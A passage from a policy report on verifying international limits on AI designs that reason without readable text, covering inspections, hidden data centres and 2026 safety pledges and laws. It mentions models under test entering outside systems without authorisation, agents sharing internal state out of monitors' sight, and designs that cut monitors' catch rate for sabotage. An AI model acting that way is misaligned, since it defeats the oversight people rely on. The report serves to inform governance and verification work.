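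The MIRI draft would also let officials limit the speed of connections between chips. Ordinary training requires servers to exchange far more data than answering requests does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that such limits may do little to slow reinforcement learning, because much of it consists of generating text. The limits also would not reveal looping, since a model can repeat its layers without sending more data to other servers.

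However, a speed limit on connections between servers could close a gap in the depth rule, under which agents sharing their internal numbers barely register. In the 60-layer model, the stored numbers for one token could take up about 2 megabytes (60 layers × 2 lists × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes), compared with about four bytes for a token of text. Many designs store much less, but still thousands of times more than the text. A tight enough limit would let agents on different servers exchange written messages but not share everything they had stored. It would have to be very tight, because an ordinary fast connection of 25 gigabits a second could carry the stored numbers for about 1,600 tokens every second.

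### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees can report things that cables and cameras would not reveal, such as a second version of the code. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the most ready to use of their methods, because such programmes are fairly simple and have precedents. Their effectiveness is uncertain, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

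If each person who knows about a banned model has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 87% when 100 people know and 18% when ten do. A large commercial service would probably involve hundreds of people who knew roughly how the model worked, while an army could restrict the knowledge to a small unit.

The MIRI draft would cancel any secrecy contract that stopped an employee from reporting a violation. It would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage abroad. American and Chinese officials would also interview AI researchers. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence would make it riskier for the researcher to answer honestly.

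Interviewers can protect trade secrets by asking narrow questions, for instance whether any model in use runs its layers more than three times. A whistleblower who hands over documents could expose much more, so Baker and colleagues favour narrow whistleblower programmes that keep reports out of public view.

### Undeclared sites

The host could comply at every declared site and still run the banned model somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is likely to fail first at hidden sites. They conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A row of cooling towers looks out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because a site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre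 container.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, which found every site above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but around a million might still be unaccounted for.

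Electricity records could expose much smaller sites, as Parshall (2026) shows in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. That would stand out on a household meter, and on most business meters too, because businesses usually use less power at night. Utilities already carry out similar investigations. In British Columbia, where thieves were stealing power for about 4,000 cannabis farms of roughly this size, the utility cut the theft by more than 80%.

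A careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or office block that used at least five times as much power as the chips. Inspectors would then have to visit likely buildings. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios they would need to make around 30,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a secret training network within two years. America's workplace safety agency makes about that many now.

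Random visits are more likely to detect a network of many hidden sites than a single one. If 500,000 buildings could hide a small cluster and 100 of them did, about 15,000 random visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one building did, the same chance would require 475,000 visits.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so this problem is especially serious for a ban on deployment. At 20% of capacity, 16 H100s running the example model with four loops would generate about 4,000 tokens a second, enough for 80 agents working continuously at 50 tokens a second each. The MIRI draft, which is designed to limit training, would not require the owner to register those chips. The parties to a depth limit could therefore verify only large-scale deployment, and would have to concentrate on stopping anyone from training banned models.

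A cheat can still get around that by spreading training across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that the draft already forbids this but that the rule can be hard to enforce. If inspectors found one cluster below the reporting size, its owner could deny doing anything wrong.

Some hiding places would be difficult for a cheating state to use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large data centre on the seabed might be completely invisible once it was running. But other states would have a good chance of noticing its construction if they watched the few shipyards and cable-laying vessels that could do the work. Large training runs also need frequent hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater.

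### Use inside a company or an army

A company that uses a model only for its own research has no customers who might notice something odd, and it may send very little data out of the data centre. An AI agent could run experiments inside for a month and produce a one-page summary, so a device on the outside cables would record almost nothing. Inspectors would need logs from inside the data centre, where the company's secrets are.

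Armies and intelligence agencies will resist even more. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues recognise that these agencies may not want any monitoring, and that other countries may consider special treatment unfair. The Oxford report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the model may run on a chip inside a drone instead of in a data centre.

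A state that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 a year in each country and requires the host to grant access within 24 hours. But the executive council must first approve the inspection, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it.

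Even without a veto, 24 hours is too long, because an engineer could delete the banned model and load a permitted one in that time. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, which might stop someone from removing a truckload of chips but would not prevent the model from being swapped. A challenge inspection can find undeclared hardware, but to find out what the hardware was running last week, inspectors need records that the host could not alter.

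### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the easiest to inspect, because anyone can calculate their depth from the published code, and anyone with enough chips can rerun their answers without exposing a secret. They are also the hardest to control, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using the powerful open-weight models that already exist, so their draft limits only further training.

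Users can also change the design. Suppose a company publishes the 60-layer model with three loops, which complies with the limit. A user who edits the code to run a fourth loop would exceed the limit. The company would not have broken the rule, and the user may be in a country that never signed the treaty. The extra loop might make the model worse, but some further training might fix that.

A treaty would therefore have to control publication. Developers could calculate a model's depth before releasing it and test whether it works with more loops than they intended. If a model failed these checks, the parties could forbid its release. This would heavily restrict open research, since it would cover models that were harmless as published.

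If a company outside the treaty published a banned model, people in both rival states could download it the same day. Inspectors could still check large public services. They could buy access to a service that claimed to run a permitted open-weight model and compare its answers with those from their own runs of that model, provided the service gave them the technical details they needed. This would not work for private use on a few chips.

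### Could two rivals start now?

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states had adopted it in 2025. The agreement would rely on inspectors staying at the sites until better tools existed. They cite an estimate that chips able to report securely on their own use would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be ready in months. Fitting the technology to existing chips might then take another year or two.

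The Oxford report is also fairly optimistic. It concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on the AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable verification is possible eventually, but expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper by Chinese and Western researchers, is cautious too. It says that some methods are more mature than others and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will require more research and testing.

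These views concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Confirming that a large data centre has stopped training is much easier than confirming the depth of every model it runs. Two rival states could begin now with chip registers, code inspections and interviews, and would probably catch a company that deployed a banned design on a large scale. They could not yet be confident that each other's armies were complying. Early verification systems may also miss violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties, but some in the weaker, earlier ones.

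Institutional problems may delay verification as much as technical ones. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI, and that several American agencies are competing for the role. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

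The parties would also have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. In the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, the two sides disagreed about inspections, partly because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to an article in War on the Rocks, each side's position was a political judgement about acceptable uncertainty, not a technical finding. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. A depth limit could similarly exempt military sites and small clusters, but the most worrying models might then end up there.

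## What governments and companies have agreed to: autonomous weapons and the 2026 pledges

States have been negotiating over AI in weapons since 2013. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also bans blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons. That autumn, AI companies and governments also signed two voluntary pledges about the most advanced general-purpose models.

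### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon picks and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The Pentagon's directive on these weapons describes a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. The ICRC uses nearly the same definition.

Both definitions depend on what the weapon does and ignore how it works inside. Israel's Harpy drone, designed in the 1980s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it, which takes only fairly simple electronics. A newer drone might use a neural network to recognise tanks. Both drones meet the definitions, and replacing one network architecture with another would not change that. Such definitions don't go out of date when engineers change the design. But compliance is hard to check, because a software update can remove the step at which a person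 approves the attack.

The definition also covers weapons that armed forces have relied on for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor might react too slowly. The negotiators had to decide which autonomous weapons to ban, and some of the answers were very narrow. In a 2018 position paper, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, involve no human at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do things that people did not expect. A ban limited to such weapons would restrict China very little, because hardly any army would want a weapon it could not switch off.

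Many states now favour banning autonomous weapons that people cannot control or use lawfully, and restricting the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second ban is the closest the talks have come to a rule against opaque AI. An army whose targeting software reasoned in numbers might have trouble complying with it. However, the ICRC's wording concerns the weapon's effects, so the army could argue that field trials had made those predictable.

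States also disagree about how much control a person must have. Supporters of a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer who approved 100 strikes an hour would be involved in every one, but would have only 36 seconds to consider each.

More than 120 states want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia says the existing laws of war are enough, and the United States has preferred voluntary principles. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so either country can block a treaty. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, but its resolutions on this are not binding. In December 2024 it backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A year later the United States also voted against a similar resolution.

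The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) describes the November compromise, which gives experts two years to write the rules. States have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

If the experts finish on time, they will deliver the text 15 years after the talks began. The laser ban took nine years from the first Swedish and Swiss proposal. The autonomous weapons talks have taken longer because autonomy is more useful to armies than blinding lasers were. In Ukraine, for example, drones can already follow a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. A lack of proof does not explain the longer talks, since supporters of both bans relied mainly on predictions of harm.

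An architecture treaty could borrow the functional approach and ban any system that can reason at length without readable text, whatever its internal structure. Opaque serial depth is already close to such a definition. But the Geneva talks suggest that defining systems by function doesn't make agreement easier once the function has become useful.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for any AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models under test got into outside systems. Anthropic's models did so without authorisation in four cases.

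The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

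None of this depends on a model's architecture. The accord does not define what counts as proof that a control works or set a limit that a model must stay within. If an auditor reported that monitors had become much worse at catching sabotage, the company could still deploy the model.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this a vague reference that keeps tougher federal rules possible. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

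The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies then agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The deadlines are an improvement because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

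A government task force led by the director of national intelligence agreed the dates with the companies. It had told AI companies in October to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company that depends on government contracts or goodwill might take the warning seriously, though the accord gives the task force no penalty to impose.

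Some companies have promised more on their own. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators with that access could see which models staff use internally and how well the monitoring works, so they could judge a suspect architecture much better than an auditor who visits once a year.

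### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. The list was still changing, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI.

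OpenAI and Anthropic signed both pledges. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the White House Accord. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed.

The developers who signed have promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They have also promised to be able to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. A rule that applied only to public release would not cover those two stages.

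The Paris Call is more specific than the accord about evidence. The signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results. If companies reported monitorability this way, outsiders could compare different developers' designs. The signatories also see value in sharing information about "precursor signals of serious harm". A sharp fall in monitorability would arguably be one, so a government could warn others before anyone was hurt.

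A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the declaration. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has little effect in a country without such standards. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits.

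The published wording varies. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification but don't explain how it would be done. The Canadian text may just be an earlier draft.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so an agreement there would cover the main countries absent from Paris. It would also need their consent, which would probably weaken it.

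### Guterres asks for a framework within a year

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

In 2023 Secretary-General Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but he could not impose that deadline, and states ended 2026 with an agreement to start drafting. His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue the new framework. The appeal is still useful to supporters of an architecture rule because independent oversight would require a body of experts, which could examine designs as well as incidents.

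### The European reporting duty

The European Union's AI Act already legally requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice finished in July 2025. A company that signs the code must send a report on each of these models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before selling the model in Europe.

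In 2025 Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that the code turns this request into a filing to the AI Office. The code also mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an emerging safety measure.

Much of the burden of proof is on the developer, who has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. The Commission can demand more information, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

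These powers make the AI Act the strongest existing tool against a harmful architecture, even though the Act doesn't ban any design. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. It is unclear whether a loss of monitorability would justify a recall without an incident. The duties probably don't cover a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

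### Bills in the United States

US law gives the government no comparable power. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window in which companies can let national security agencies examine their most cyber-capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government cannot approve or block a launch.

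Senate negotiators have discussed a plan to let the federal government block the release of certain AI models it judges unsafe, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The plan would also require developers to design their most advanced products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws.

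The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In mid-September they had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, which could decide the outcome when an architecture is tested. Klobuchar insists that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models.

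Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, unveiled on 23 September, goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It has not become law, and its chances look poor with a Republican Senate majority and a president who wants companies to police themselves. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

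To compare these measures, suppose an American company builds a model with the hypothetical design from the comparison of the two draft treaties. The design lowers the share of sabotage attempts that monitors catch from 90% to 70%. The company uses the model internally for three months, then releases it worldwide.

| Measure | During internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor may report the drop to the board | The company decides |
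| Paris Call | The company must be able to shut the model down | The company discloses the drop as a known risk |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably little effect | The AI Office receives a report and could restrict the model in Europe |
| Senate plan, if enacted | Probably no power to block | The government could block the release, and the company could sue |
| Sanders bill, if enacted | Banned only if the model counts as superintelligence | Banned only if the model counts as superintelligence |

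Only the EU measure is both in force and backed by penalties. None of the five would clearly stop the company from using the model internally, which is where undetected sabotage of AI research would happen.

### How far states might go

ABC News reports that in September Amodei ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by difficulty. The most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on models that can build better versions of themselves would be harder still.

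A ban on an architecture would probably require more of states than the test but less than the speed limit. States would have to give up something useful, which a ban on AI-made bioweapons does not require, but they could keep improving models with other designs. Every agreement signed in 2026 requires far less than an architecture ban would.

The United States and China have reached one very limited agreement on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to accept because neither side wanted a machine to make that decision, and it included no inspections.

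An architecture ban would be harder to agree on. In an example with invented values, a state loses 5 points of advantage by giving up a design and gains 8 if its rival gives up the same design. Joining is worthwhile only if the state thinks the rival is more than 62.5% likely to comply (5 ÷ 8). A state that has joined would save 5 points by cheating but lose 8 if inspectors caught it and the rival withdrew, so cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is above the same 62.5%.

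Better verification therefore makes an agreement more attractive to honest states and riskier for dishonest ones. With current methods, inspectors could probably reach odds like these only for large public services.

### China's position

China's statements are compatible with a rule on readable reasoning. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control. It calls for developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, and for technology that people can review, monitor and trace. A model that reasoned at length in numbers rather than readable text would fit that description badly.

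In the same document, China opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. It wants international AI governance to happen within the United Nations. In July 2025 China also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. China would therefore be more likely to accept a rule negotiated at the UN than one drafted by American companies and their allies. It would probably also ask for something in return, such as looser American controls on chip exports.

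These statements are general, and China's position on autonomous weapons shows that its support for a ban can narrow once negotiators have to define what is banned. China also has a practical reason to hesitate, because a country short of advanced chips gains more from designs that do the same work with less computation or memory, and the Chinese company ByteDance built the looped Ouro models. If China lost 7 points instead of 5 by giving up such a design, it would have to be 87.5% sure that the United States would comply.

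Relations between the US and China were getting worse even before the autumn. In July, Brookings published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

### Do limits protect the leading companies?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The argument is that leading companies ask for rules that they can afford and smaller competitors cannot. Amodei's plan includes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and a thorough assessment costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If it cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million.

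The objection is stronger against some architecture rules than others. A depth limit would be cheap to obey, since depth is quick to calculate. Staged sabotage tests and controlled comparisons would be expensive, so requiring them from everyone would favour large companies. A ban on new designs could also protect incumbents, because a newcomer with few chips has its best chance of competing if it finds a more efficient architecture. Governments could reduce both problems by exempting smaller models and paying for the tests themselves.

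The companies' behaviour only partly fits the theory of regulatory capture. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for binding rules, which is consistent with the theory. But Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call, though they have just as much to gain from keeping competitors out.

### Would limits help a rival?

ABC News reports that the White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China, and lists competition, profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles to slowing down. A country that gave up an efficient architecture on its own would impose the monitorability tax on its companies while their foreign competitors avoided it.

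Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares such limits to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

The comparison suits an architecture ban fairly well, because both sides would keep their readable models and those models' capabilities. It fails on speed, because a country that left a missile treaty needed years to build more missiles, whereas one that had secretly kept a banned model could deploy it the same day.

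A treaty could protect its first members by taking effect only when the leading AI powers have all joined. The 1996 nuclear test ban has a similar condition, which requires 44 named states to ratify it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are not currently parties, so the ban is still not in force after 30 years. An architecture treaty that named only the United States and China would have a better chance of taking effect, but either country could still block it.
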